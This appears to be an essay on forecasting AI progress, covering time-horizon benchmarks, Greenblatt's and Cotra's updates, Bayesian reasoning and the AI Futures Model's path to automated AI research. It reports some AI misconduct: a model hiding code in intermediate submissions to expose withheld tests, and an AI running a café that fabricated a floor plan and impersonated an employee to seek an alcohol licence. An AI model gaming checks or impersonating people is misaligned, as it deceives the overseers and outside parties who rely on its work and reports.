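A task can be easy to check and still need new ideas. For example, a test can show that a program is too slow without showing how to make it faster. An AI that improves its work through many small corrections does badly when it needs a clever idea for the next improvement or has to understand the whole system before changing any of it. Greenblatt cites software that runs across many machines as a case of this. His most dramatic estimates apply only to software that is easy to check and needs no ideas beyond those already on the internet.

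### Months of software, days of research

In early 2026, Greenblatt built a system for directing AI agents and tried it on two software projects, each of which would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, and the AI then did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result matched or nearly matched a fairly complex commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code was poor in both, and the AI tended to treat the work as finished before trying any serious improvements, so he had to prompt it to continue.

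A similar setup made little more than a week's progress at best on the heavily optimised AI research task described earlier. That task was also easy to check, but it needed good ideas, so the difference between the trials is mainly evidence that AI advances more slowly when a task needs good ideas.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a larger test developed with METR, supports the software result. It requires an AI to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. The model may have seen the original code in training, but AI also rebuilt several programs that it showed no sign of having memorised. The Decoder reported that when the benchmark came out, the best model scored 56% and every model failed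 the most complex programs.

Automatic tests can overstate AI's abilities, because they only measure what someone thought to test. METR (2025) had early-2025 agents work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects couldn't use as it was, because of missing tests, bad formatting or poor quality.

Greenblatt had expected time horizons on easily checked software to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. He raised his estimate to 20 times and thought well over 100 times was plausible. He attributed most of the gap to METR's remaining unsolved tasks being harder to check and harder to do in small steps, and doubted that METR had simply failed to get the models' best performance.

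For a random sample of the work inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. By these figures, an AI with a five-hour horizon on METR's tasks could do about 100 hours' worth of easily checked software work, but only about two hours' worth of a company's ordinary work. Naam compared METR's tasks with internal work at OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate, and found a more than 30-fold gap instead of a two- or three-fold one. These estimates are so far apart that the two methods may be measuring different things.

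How much this speeds up AI research depends on which parts of it a computer can check. The table follows Greenblatt's assessment.

| Part of AI research | Is it cheap to check? |
|---|---|
| Writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment or model design | Yes, by comparing it at small scale with a slow version known to be correct |
| Building well-specified internal tools | Yes |
| Testing prompts and the software that surrounds a model | Yes, if there is a good, cheap benchmark |
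| Very small training experiments | Often, though useful ones may need new ideas |
| Building environments in which to train AI | Unclear, because flaws are hard to spot and may or may not matter |
| Collecting and processing data | Unclear |
| Speeding up full-scale training runs | Often not, because the check is itself an expensive experiment |
| Choosing ideas, setting up experiments and interpreting the results | Usually not, because this takes judgment |

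Greenblatt expects that superb performance on only the easily checked parts of research would speed it up moderately, until something else became the bottleneck. But he isn't confident about how much research is easy to check, and companies might find ways to recast more of it as easily checked tasks. As a deliberately absurd example, he imagines AI doing such tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people, with no other improvement. He thinks AI research would then accelerate enormously, perhaps through vast numbers of tiny experiments.

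### One long task or many short ones

The first commenter on Greenblatt's post gave another explanation for his results. The commenter argued that a company could rebuild an existing program even if it hired any number of people for only a few days each. Each newcomer could pick one failing test, look at how the original program behaves, fix the problem and rerun the tests to make sure nothing else had broken. The commenter therefore thought the real horizon on such projects might be a few days or a week, even if one person working alone would need a year.

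This explanation also fits the flaws in the AI's work, since a huge team of newcomers would also make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover and write code that is hard to maintain. If the explanation is right, AI does well partly because the projects are easy to divide, so more training on checkable tasks may not bring similar success on work that is hard to divide.

Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought a horizon of a few days was reasonably likely by the commenter's definition. But he said an AI with even that short a horizon could have large effects. An AI that could match a team whose members each stayed for only a week might speed up AI research a lot, whereas one that could only do one-week tasks would matter much less. AI systems might also become better than people at working this way, since they can already absorb large amounts of written information very quickly.

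The commenter accepted that the effects could be large but expected people to stay closely involved for longer. I find their reading of the software trials persuasive, because rebuilding a program from its tests is about as easy to divide as a large project can be. That reading doesn't settle how much of AI research can be divided the same way.

Cotra had made a more general version of the argument in Planned Obsolescence in March 2026. People can't usefully divide a one-hour job, such as fixing a single bug, because each step depends on the one before. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide. A month's work divides fairly well, and companies almost always divide projects that take several person-years. She compares large software projects to a school arithmetic test with 100 questions, which is really 100 separate tasks of thirty seconds each.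 A mathematician's year of work on one conjecture may be a rare example of a task that really is a year long.

Taken to the extreme, this would mean that AI agents able to do 80-hour tasks reliably could make steady progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work and manage it, while others would do the pieces and keep careful records. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that a task list doesn't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that sense might itself take two months. But she thought the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software, because AI agents can cheaply do far more planning and record-keeping than any human team would tolerate.

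### Why horizons could jump and METR's tasks ran out

If long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, the time horizon could start to grow faster than exponentially, because METR measures tasks by how long one person would need. A colleague of Cotra's suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead. The two times are about the same for one-hour tasks, but one person's time grows faster than the team's as projects get larger. With invented numbers, a project that takes a team one week might take one person two months, and a project that takes a team two weeks might take one person a year. An AI that progressed from the smaller project to the larger would have doubled its horizon in team time but increased it sixfold by METR's measure.

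Greenblatt also points to AI's improving ability to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake at one step in 100, and fails if it leaves any mistake unrepaired. If it repairs half of its mistakes, it has an even chance of getting through about 140 steps. If later models repair 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, that number rises to roughly 170, 230, 350 and 690. A model that repaired every mistake could continue indefinitely. Equal improvements in the repair rate therefore bring larger and larger gains. These gains come sooner on easily checked tasks, where mistakes are easier to spot. Greenblatt thought AI had already reached the stage of increasing gains on easily checked software tasks.

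METR's existing tasks couldn't have shown such a jump clearly. Once an AI can do most of the longest tasks, the fitted success curve crosses 50% at task lengths for which METR has little or no data. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in that range at least some of the time. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

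With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis also began to matter. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to cheat. It tried to cheat more often than any other public model they had tested with that setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal tests it wasn't supposed to see. Such cheating also matters for training, because an automatic check is useful there only if fooling it is harder than passing it honestly.

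In November, METR published a new version with much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is very fast, but still ordinary exponential growth. A working week is well short of the 100 hours that Cotra had guessed in March for the end of the year, though above her January median of 24 hours.

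METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

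### Messy work

Most jobs are less tidy than METR's original tasks. As of early July 2026, Wiblin had collected several attempts to measure how AI does at messier work. The tidiest was OpenAI's GDPval, a set of well-defined tasks from 44 professions. When it came out in September 2025, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time, though the later graders were AI models.

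Results were much worse when AI had to run something for months. In the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, an AI starts with $500 and manages a vending machine. Within a year, models' final balances had risen from about $1,000 to about $10,000, but the benchmark's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The models seldom tried to work out which overall strategy would win.

The company Andon Labs put AI in charge of two real businesses. At a café in Stockholm, the AI hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied for permission to put tables outside. It also invented a floor plan for that application, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, and impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol licence. After two months, the café had sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. The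 balance of the other business, a shop in San Francisco, fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. The losses are weaker evidence of the AI's limits than its mistakes are, because many cafés run by people also fail and nobody ran a matching one for comparison.

On AA-Briefcase, which tests AI on a month's worth of work in fields such as product management, Fable 5 met every requirement on only about 3% of tasks. Wiblin concluded that AI had moved "from catastrophic failure to mere failure" at messy work. He couldn't tell whether the gap between messy and tidy work was shrinking, because nobody has a scale that measures both.

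Newer models still have the same weakness. METR's November update included tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

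Todd (2026) points out in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that AI can be worse at tasks that are hard to check and still be improving at them. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on such tasks. On one set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 could complete none in March, while GPT-6.2 could complete about 16% by November. On a test of judging philosophical and conceptual arguments, AI would match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. Scores on a test of research taste began rising faster around the start of 2026.

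These gains are real, but someone had to make each skill measurable before they could show up. The test of research taste, for instance, rewards experiments that reach a given result with less computing power, which a computer can check. METR's test-design task needed expert readers, and the models produced nothing useful on it. Todd replies that tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, and that the usual training methods still work on the harder-to-check ones but take longer. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills.

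Todd also thinks a better learning algorithm could close the gap much sooner, perhaps within a year, because finding one is probably itself a verifiable task. But AI could test thousands of candidates only if small experiments can show which algorithms will work in large models. If each test requires a full-scale training run, the search is among the tasks that Greenblatt considers too expensive to check.

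## How far surprises on easy tasks should move forecasts of extreme milestones

In January, Cotra chose two tasks in each of five categories. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier task in each pair by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. In *Hurtling through 2026* she scored all ten predictions as of 13 August, leaving much of the checking to two AI models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol.

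| Category | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal or conference | Done "in spirit" |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at the card game Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
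| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones that sell | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, or a visual novel clearly better than *Long Live the Queen* | Not done |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute film with two characters | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible by December |
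| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |

Several of these were close calls. AI seems to have every skill needed to organize a birthday party, but Cotra found no documented case of it doing so. Fable thought it had probably happened already, Sol disagreed, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. At Slay the Spire, AI agents using software built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty but none of the 21 runs played two levels higher.

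Cotra judged mathematics well ahead of her predictions, both game categories a bit ahead, and video and logistics roughly on track. AI seemed to her to be reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

Her January odds allow a rough check on that impression. They imply that AI would do five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. If the chances built up evenly over the year, it should have done about three by mid-August. It had done four, counting the two doubtful passes, which is a third more than expected. But ten tasks are too few to measure the speed of progress precisely, since one pass fewer would have put AI exactly on schedule and one more would have made its progress two thirds faster than expected.

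Cotra was still working out what the results meant for the extreme milestones. In a footnote to the Planned Obsolescence post, she gave two reasons not to raise their probabilities mechanically. She had chosen easily specified tasks, which favour AI, and in January several people whose views she respects had told her that her predictions were probably somewhat too bullish.

Their doubts affect her starting probability but not the strength of the new evidence. Suppose she decided that her 10% for full automation should have been 6%. Evidence strong enough to raise 10% to 17% would then only bring her back to 10%.

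### Speeding up the whole forecast

The mechanical rule is to assume that if easy milestones arrive 1.4 times as fast as expected, all the others will too, and so to divide every remaining wait by 1.4. Applying it requires a full distribution of waiting times, because a forecast of 10% within a year doesn't show how much probability falls just after that year.

A lognormal distribution is a reasonable choice, since it has a long right tail and never goes below zero. The logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. If the median wait is four years, close to Cotra's forecast of early 2030 for parity, and the chance of automation within one year is 10%, the spread of the bell curve must be

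σ = ln 4 / 1.28 ≈ 1.08

If progress is *k* times as fast as expected, the chance of automation within a year becomes

Φ((ln *k* − ln 4) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

| Speed of progress compared with the forecast | Chance within one year | Chance within four years |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 10% | 50% |
| 1.18 times | 13% | 56% |
| 1.3 times | 15% | 60% |
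| 1.4 times | 17% | 62% |
| 1.5 times | 18% | 65% |

If only half of the surprise, in log terms, carries over from easy tasks to AI research, the figure is 1.18, the square root of 1.4. Varying the surprise across Cotra's range of 30% to 50% changes the one-year forecast by only a few percentage points, so whether the surprise carries over matters more than its exact size.

If there is no surprise, the same lognormal forecast falls to 6% by mid-August because less of the year is left. Applying the full speed-up of 1.4 to the whole year brings it back to just under 10%, so someone who still said 10% in August would have applied the mechanical rule in full.

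Forecasters have used the rule on real predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, judging by its quantitative predictions. At that pace, the takeoff they had set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also accounted for the slowdown they expected in the growth of training computing power and staff.

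Lifland and Kokotajlo's result depends on how they average the predictions. Grouping them by category gives 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Stretching the scenario's timeline from its publication in April 2025 puts superintelligence in late 2029 at a 58% pace and in mid-2028 at an 84% pace. They thought the grouped figures were better, but by July new data had raised their preferred estimate to about 75%.

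### When one skill holds up the rest

The mechanical rule treats AI research as a single skill improving at one rate. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in March that automating research would also take "research judgment" and "creativity", at which AI still seemed worse than people. Suppose, as a simplification, that full automation needs both good execution (writing code and running experiments) and good judgment, and that AI acquires the two independently. Results on the easy tasks would then be evidence only about execution.

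The table shows three ways to reach the same 10%. In the last column, execution improves 1.4 times as fast as expected, with the same spread as before, and judgment improves on schedule.

| Chance that execution is ready within a year | Chance that judgment is ready | Chance of both | Chance of both after the surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 11% |
| 40% | 25% | 10% | 13% |
| 12.5% | 80% | 10% | 16% |

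Faster progress on execution should hardly change the forecast if judgment was going to be the last skill AI acquired. The first row looks closest to 2026, since AI's research taste has lagged behind its ability to write software. But the same larger models and better training could improve both judgment and execution, so the two probably aren't independent.

### How much likelier the surprise was

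The mechanical rule needs a guess about how much of the surprise carries over. Bayes' rule replaces that guess with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if full automation will arrive by the deadline than if it won't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The table uses invented probabilities for the surprise.

| Chance of the surprise if automation is near | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
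|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 12% |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% |
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |

The second column is the one that matters. AI companies train their models heavily on work that a computer can check, so rapid progress on such work could be likely even if automation is decades away. The mechanical rule's 17% implies a ratio of about 1.8, and its 13% implies a ratio of about 1.35.

There is also a limit on how much any observation can raise a forecast. Since the chance of the surprise can't exceed 100% even when automation is near,

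P(near, given the surprise) ≤ P(near) / P(surprise)

Cotra gave the Olympiad problem an 80% chance, so solving it could raise a 10% forecast to at most 12.5%. Passing one of the 20% tasks could raise it to as much as 50%. A failure can move the forecast more when success was likely. If AI would almost certainly (say, with 98% probability) manage the birthday party in any year when it automated AI research, then failing to manage it by December would cut the forecast from 10% to 1%.

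Cotra's January odds implied about a one-in-three chance that AI would pass at least four of the ten tasks by mid-August, assuming the tasks are independent and the chance of passing each builds up evenly over the year. The scorecard can therefore raise a 10% forecast to no more than about 29%. If a result this good had a 60% chance of happening if automation was near, the forecast would rise to about 17%. If it had a 40% chance, the forecast would rise to about 12%.

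Epoch AI analysed predictions for 2025 from 421 people, half of whom expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. That half tended to predict higher test scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the later group's slight lead could easily be chance. In this survey, a year of test results therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, which gives someone undecided between the two views almost no reason to favour either.

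The survey also suggests that this is because people who expect powerful AI to take decades may think tests are a poor guide to it, so they need not expect slow progress on tests. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagrees with Lifland largely on this point. However, most scores in 2025 landed near the median prediction. Scores in 2026 were often far above it, so they could separate the two groups better.

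### What carries over

The best reason for a large update is that success on hard, checkable tasks may come from a general ability that helps with everything else. Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that huge software projects had seemed difficult and that he hadn't expected AI to manage them so soon, so he raised his estimates of AI's overall ability and of how well reinforcement learning works. Wiblin points out that AI agents became useful at the end of 2025 without visible progress on the obstacles sceptics had stressed, such as learning continually on the job. If more data and computing power were enough to get past those obstacles, they may be enough for some of the others.

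Scores on different tests also tend to rise together. In the 2025 survey, scores in advanced mathematics and in using graphical interfaces correlated with scores on tests closer to AI research. But the mathematics problems had answers that could be checked automatically, and Epoch AI describes even the research tasks as very "clean", with good feedback loops. A shared ability to do well on clean tasks would explain the correlation just as well as general ability.

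Some easy tasks can also help bring about automation. An AI that writes fast, correct experimental code speeds up the research that produces its successor, whereas one that makes visual novels doesn't. So a surprise in software deserves a larger update than an equal surprise in games. Software isn't among the ten tasks, but Cotra forecast it separately. Her January median was a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, which implied a doubling about every five months. On METR's longer tasks in November, the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or 1.4 times as fast as she forecast, which matches her impression from the other tasks.

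Forecasters who judge by AI's success at software may still overestimate how close it is to replacing a company's staff. METR compares AI with people who have never seen the code. Wiblin thinks someone who knew the code well might finish some of these tasks in a tenth of the time. As AI takes over coding, staff also spend less time on it, so forecasters can infer less and less from AI's coding progress about the work that staff still do.

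### Forecasters who keep being wrong

A surprise can also be evidence about the forecaster. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated progress, and they did so slightly.

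The worst forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median guess of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Todd also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

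If forecasters make the same mistake about everything, their forecasts of extreme milestones are also too late. But Todd traced most of the error to two specific causes. AI began improving faster in 2024, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the new trend and the old one. Todd also hadn't fully recognized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big an advance as one from 10% to 20%. After Todd corrected both mistakes, the later forecasts were more accurate. Cotra set her 24-hour median similarly, starting from the long-run trend and adding a bit in case the recent one was faster. Correcting that mistake would raise her forecasts for software, but it would affect her 10% only if she had used the same trend to reach it.

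Cotra's past forecasts have erred in both directions. According to Planned Obsolescence, she overestimated progress in 2025 on almost every test except FrontierMath, but underestimated AI companies' combined annualised revenue, which reached $30.5 billion rather than the roughly $17 billion she expected. She still came third of the 421 people in the survey. Because she was too optimistic about tests one year and too pessimistic about several tasks the next, one summer of faster AI progress than she expected is weak evidence of a lasting bias.

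Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so they have not underestimated everything.

### Counting the same evidence twice

By mid-August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. A forecaster shouldn't multiply the likelihood ratios of these results as if each were separate evidence that automation is near. That would require the results to be independent of each other both if automation is near and if it isn't. But they came from the same few models within a couple of months, and after the first few proofs, the rest were much less surprising in either case. Even if each result were very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, multiplying twelve of them would give almost 9, enough to mistakenly raise a 10% forecast to about 50%.

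Acceleration is also easy to count twice. Greenblatt's forecast already assumed that AI would speed up its own development as full automation approached. When he learned that AI was further along than he had thought, he also came to expect faster progress during 2026, but he warned against treating that faster progress as additional evidence.

For example, a forecaster might expect research to run at 1.4 times its old pace in mid-2027 and AI to automate it fully in mid-2030. If research reaches that pace in mid-2026 instead, everything may be a year ahead, so the forecast for full automation moves to mid-2029, three years away. Dividing those three years by 1.4 would move it to August 2028, but that would count the acceleration twice, because the original forecast already assumed that research would run at 1.4 times its old pace or faster during those years.

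A single impressive model can also change several of the estimates behind a forecast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend. He also cut the time horizon at 80% success that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A threefold increase takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone makes the forecast date more than six months earlier.

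One change is to the estimate of how fast the time horizon is growing and the other is to how long it has to get, so making both isn't necessarily double counting. But if METR's tasks suit Opus 4.6 unusually well, both estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

Forecasters can also double-count reasons for caution. By March, Cotra had heard from other forecasters that 10% was a bit high, and the surprise in software had brought her back to that figure. If their doubts had already lowered her forecast, citing them again in August against new surprises in mathematics and games would count them twice, which would make her second reason weaker than her first.

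A milestone that arrives exactly when expected can still shorten the forecast for later ones. If two milestones must happen in sequence, and each wait is exponentially distributed with a median of three years, the median total wait is about 7.3 years. If the first wait lasts exactly three years, the median total falls to six. Similarly, Greenblatt says he would have shortened his timelines even if faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons had begun exactly when he expected, because that would have ruled out some of the slowest futures. By the same reasoning, Cotra's "on track" results for video and logistics could slightly raise her odds on any milestone that depends on the same abilities.

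### Greenblatt's update and Cotra's

Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to about 26%. His odds rose from 0.18 to 0.35, a likelihood ratio of 2. He also gave 30% for parity, but comparing that with his earlier 15% for full automation would inflate the ratio to 2.4. If his forecast had the same spread as the lognormal one above, the change would be equivalent to expecting everything to happen about 1.5 times as fast.

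A ratio of 2 probably overstates what he learned from easy tasks, because he also expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026 and thought better software for directing AI agents would bring larger gains than he had assumed. He weighed these against AI's poor taste and judgment, which were improving more slowly. He described his numbers as unstable and had moved towards longer timelines in the week before he published them.

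Cotra gave 10% in January, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the same figure in March. She wrote that it felt right "again", which suggests that her estimate had dropped in between, though she gave no lower figure. If it had dropped to 7%, returning to 10% would take a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, and if it had dropped to 5%, a ratio of about 2. In that case, she and Greenblatt may have learned about the same amount from those few months.

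Cotra's forecast also had an earlier deadline, which left ten months for AI to acquire research judgment, while Greenblatt's left almost three years. She thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, so her 10% for that year is compatible with a large update for 2028.

### Losing a trend

Cotra's main argument in March was that, for the first time, she had no solid trend to extrapolate that would rule out automation soon. In January she still had one, because time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. By March, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and METR was running out of tasks long enough to test it.

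AI had solved longer tasks than she expected, which is evidence that automation is nearer. METR's test could also no longer measure further progress. That alone is poor evidence that automation is nearer, because it would happen whenever AI got past the test's longest tasks, whether automation was one year away or twenty.

When a trend stops being informative, that can still justify raising a forecast that the trend had kept low. Suppose a forecaster would give automation a 12% chance without knowing about time horizons, and a slow trend lowers this to 8%. If the trend then stops being informative, the forecast should return to 12%. Raising it above 12% would take positive evidence, such as the tasks that Opus 4.6 solved. On this reading, Cotra's return to 10% makes sense, but the loss of the trend alone wouldn't have justified a much higher forecast.

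The old trend never ruled out much, because nobody knows what time horizon full automation would need. Todd thought AI was on track for a horizon of six hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. Kokotajlo's revised requirement for an Automated Coder is one working year, or about 2,000 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, getting from six hours to 2,000 would take about two and a half years, until mid-2029. The trend is solid enough to count as evidence against 2027, but only for someone who accepts the requirement and expects growth to stay exponential.

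### Evidence that deserves a larger update

The most useful observations are those that would be rare unless automation were near. AI proving another set of theorems is no longer such an observation. Measurements of AI's effect on research are more useful because that effect is part of the feedback loop itself. In August, Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines only slightly while AI was passing Cotra's milestones early. In November, they moved their forecasts to 2027 after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic.

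In August they had also begun to rely less on time horizons and more on coding uplift, which measures how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They subtract 1 from the uplift, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and extrapolate the result. Rises from 1.5 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 5 therefore each count as one doubling. They still have to guess how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide, but at least the measurement comes from work inside AI companies.

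An AI-run wedding would also be more informative than another proof, since Cotra thinks unreliability and poor judgment prevent AI from running one now. But AI could conceivably automate AI research before it can run a wedding.

Stronger evidence would be an AI that chose expensive experiments better than the best researchers. Greenblatt thinks this ability might be enough for full automation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters had a 50% chance of seeing such an AI before the deadline if automation was near and a 2% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio would be 25, which would raise a 10% forecast to 74%.

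A company could also test Cotra's definition on a small scale by leaving a random sample of its research projects entirely to AI for several months and comparing them with similar projects that people still worked on. If the AI-only projects advanced at least three quarters as fast, AI would have met her threshold on that sample. The sample would have to be random, because a test limited to projects with easily checked results would have the same weakness as Cotra's ten tasks.

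## Forecasts for 2027 and the case against them

The best-known forecasts for 2027 come from the AI Futures Project. In August 2026, only one of its three forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, put his median date for the automation of coding before 2028. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, everyone who wrote the group's new forecast said that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

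### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project uses a model that simulates AI taking over AI research in three stages. Each run draws its inputs at random from ranges the forecaster chooses partly from data and partly by intuition.

The coding stage ends with an Automated Coder. To estimate when one would arrive, the December 2025 version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizon until it reached the length the forecaster thought an Automated Coder would need. It then adjusted for slower growth in chips and staff, and for AI speeding up its own development. The model also allowed each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the last. The authors expect this because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

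The forecast date depends mostly on the required horizon and the shape of the trend, and both are largely guesses. Kokotajlo didn't know whether the required horizon was one month or 100 years. The gap between those is about ten doublings, which would take more than three years at four months per doubling. When he assumed that doubling times would stay constant instead of getting shorter, his date for an Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034.

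In the research taste stage, AI progresses from an Automated Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher. This stage is shorter if AI already has good taste when it automates coding, if its taste improves quickly, or if a shortage of chips for experiments does little to hold back the extra coding.

In the last stage, the explosion itself, better taste gets more out of each experiment, but new ideas also become harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling of AI's effect on research would take 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. The doublings got shorter in 38% of his simulations, and these runs produced most of the fastest takeoffs. In the other runs, progress towards superintelligence depended more on the company getting more chips.

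### A year of revisions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues set *AI 2027* (2025) in 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year, although their medians were later. Scott Alexander described it in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, as roughly "an 80th percentile fast scenario". The group's medians for an Automated Coder have since moved several times.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
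|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | Corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods and inputs |

The December revision came mostly from changes to the model rather than news about AI. With Lifland's median inputs, the new model moved the date of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it automates coding. The old model had left out how ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, and a bug had also exaggerated AI's early effect. Slower growth in chips and staff, limits on computing power for experiments, and new estimates of other inputs each added about a year.

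The April revision did respond to events. Kokotajlo and colleagues cited the rapid growth in time horizons and the popularity of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

In August, the AI Futures Project added two more ways to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, one based on coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes engineers) and one based on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo's simplest uplift calculation assumes that uplift is 2 now, that an Automated Coder would raise it to 20, and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

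All three methods gave nearly the same date, which Kokotajlo found striking. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the inputs to all of them, and the group acknowledged that it might have subconsciously picked values that confirmed its existing views. The forecasters also remained very uncertain. Lifland and colleagues published 80% ranges of January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland.

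### From METR's estimate to 2027

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues turned METR's estimate into a forecast in four steps. They first estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. You get the same answer by raising METR's overall factor of 2 to the power of 0.8, which is METR's guess at AI's share of the acceleration. The same calculation turns METR's less likely factors of 1.3 and 3 into 1.2 and 2.4.

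They then compared the 1.7 with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI produces that speed-up about five months later, around April 2027. So this one quantity has grown sooner than *AI 2027* projected. That is evidence for the rest of the scenario only if the scenario is right about how today's speed-up relates to what follows.

Their third step was to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, which they did in several ways.

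| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
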